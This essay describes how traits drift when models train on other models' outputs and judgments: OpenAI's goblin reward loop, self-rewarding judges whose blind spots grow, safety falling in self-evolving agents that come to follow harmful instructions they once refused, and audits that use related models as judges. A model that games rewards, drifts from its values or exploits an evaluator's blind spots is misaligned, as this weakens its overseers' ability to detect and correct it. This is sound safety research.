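OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that grew across released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company later traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as elsewhere.

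During training, goblin mentions also rose in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the word more common, some of the model's answers became fine-tuning data, and training on them made the word more common still. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, and it used the word more than GPT-5.4 did.

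As in the DPO experiments, something kept pushing the trait in one direction, and copying alone didn't start the growth. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5. The investigation began after users complained and a researcher happened to suggest checking for goblins. A gradual loss of candour would be harder to find because there is no single word to search for.

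### When the judge is also a model

In many training loops, a model decides which answers to reward. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, has a model judge answers against a written list of principles. In self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, the model scores its own answers and is trained to prefer the ones it scored highest. The trained model then becomes the judge in the next round. Meta-rewarding also has the model judge its own judgments and learn from the results.

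Suppose a judge accepts answers up to 5 points more flattering than its baseline, which starts at the ideal of 0. If the judge stays fixed, the student can drift to at most 5. If each round retrains the judge on the answers it accepted, the baseline rises to 5 and the limit moves to 10, then 15. After ten rounds the limit is 50, even if the written principles never changed.

An evaluator that stays the same can still steer a model wrongly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluator drift, in which the criteria change, from a constant bias in how the evaluator selects updates. A constant bias at least gives auditors a stable target. But when developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may grow from round to round.

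Written principles also constrain a judge less than one might expect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models with unfamiliar safety policies, such as a rule that treats alcohol as unsafe. The judges mostly kept to the safety boundary they had learned in training. Replacing a judge with a newer model could therefore change the standard applied even if the written principles stay the same.

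A constitution may also fail to protect a model on prompts where it isn't applied. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a constitution-based judge scored responses to plain prompts only, while a helpfulness judge scored responses to prompts rewritten as maths. After 60 training steps, a model with assigned rules misbehaved 25–31% of the time, about the same as when the constitution covered both kinds of prompt. A model whose rules were grounded in values misbehaved 53–65% of the time, close to its results under the helpfulness judge alone. These ranges come from individual training runs, so the difference needs more testing.

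Retraining can improve a judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trained a judge alongside the model it scored, and the judge's average accuracy on a standard test of judges rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Its accuracy on safety questions rose by only 0.10 percentage points, but it started at 98.69% and had little room to improve. A fixed set of questions also can't reveal errors on the new kinds of answer that the loop produces.

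### Safety over rounds of self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in self-evolving agents, which improve by changing their parameters, memory, tools or ways of working. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model write coding tasks and learn by solving them. The model became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, as measured every ten steps on a benchmark of harmful requests. An agent trained to operate a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had refused before.

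Running a program can show whether it works, but not whether the model should have written it. A model can therefore become less likely to refuse requests it should refuse, even when the outside signal for its main task is correct. This isn't specific to self-generated data, since it can also happen during ordinary fine-tuning.

Safety also fell when the parameters stayed fixed. Shao and colleagues had a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model summarise lessons from three rounds of programming tasks. With those lessons in its context, the model refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A developer could undo this change by deleting the lessons, but could not undo a change in the parameters that way.

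By contrast, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) found that values stayed stable when six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred throughout 54 runs, one of which lasted 101 rounds. But Stroganov measured the values written in the prompts, while Shao and colleagues measured the agents' behaviour. A model could keep writing honesty into its prompt while its behaviour changed.

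*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) compared two ways to prevent a decline in safety. Without protection, safety collapsed as ability improved. A reward model that penalised unsafe outputs slowed the decline but also reduced the gains in ability. The other method identified the parts of the network responsible for refusals, then penalised changes from how those parts worked in the original model. Across three model families and two training methods, this second method kept safety above 95%, with gains in ability similar to those of the unprotected models.

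This partly freezes a system's values while its skills improve, which an ordinary target network can't do. But refusing harmful requests is a much narrower property than having good values. Researchers can locate the parts of a network that control refusals only because they know which requests the model should refuse.

### What laboratories reuse and what they measure

Laboratories already use earlier models to help build new ones. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. The goblin investigation shows that OpenAI also reuses model outputs for fine-tuning.

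Earlier models' judgments shape training too. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from a Llama model's ratings of educational value. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), researchers fine-tuned another Llama model to judge safety and quality, then used it with a rewriting model to train a third model. In these cases, new models still learn from large amounts of human text and developers choose the data and rewards, so the loops are not closed like those in the Chicago experiments.

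Anthropic reviewed tens of thousands of training transcripts from Claude Sonnet 5 for unwanted changes, using other Claude models to summarise them. It found more invented information and much more garbled text in the model's reasoning, but no clear evidence of unexpected goals.

A separate audit ran each model through about 2,900 simulated sessions. One model probed the model under test, and another, Claude Mythos Preview, scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. One measure was how far the model violated Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sonnet 5 scored better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

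Mythos Preview was therefore both the judge and one of the better-scoring models. Language models tend to favour their own outputs, so its score may be too high, though this wouldn't explain why Opus 4.8 also beat Sonnet 5. A larger concern is that related models may share blind spots, in which case the judge would miss the same problems in every generation.

Changing the tools also makes it difficult to compare models over time. Anthropic used a better investigator for Sonnet 5 than for Mythos 5, and warns that the two sets of results aren't comparable. To track drift over many releases, it would have to keep old models available and retest them whenever the tools change.

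*SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving models, measures drift from the initial model instead of the previous one. This choice of baseline matters because small changes can add up. If each release raised a score by one point, comparing it with its predecessor would show a change of only one point, even after 20 releases had raised the score by 20.

Statistics that take little compute can miss a decline. In the 15-round run from *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, four common measures of reward variation, uncertainty and variety gave no clear warning as accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model on each round's data and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's data. That gap reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. This measure can show that a loop has run out of new material, but not whether its aims have changed.

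The published comparisons of Claude models show no steady trend in either direction. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, but ahead of all earlier Claude models. Developers change the data, methods and model size between releases, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training on earlier models' outputs. Audit scores are also not the only relevant evidence. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low rather than very low. In its August 2026 risk report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
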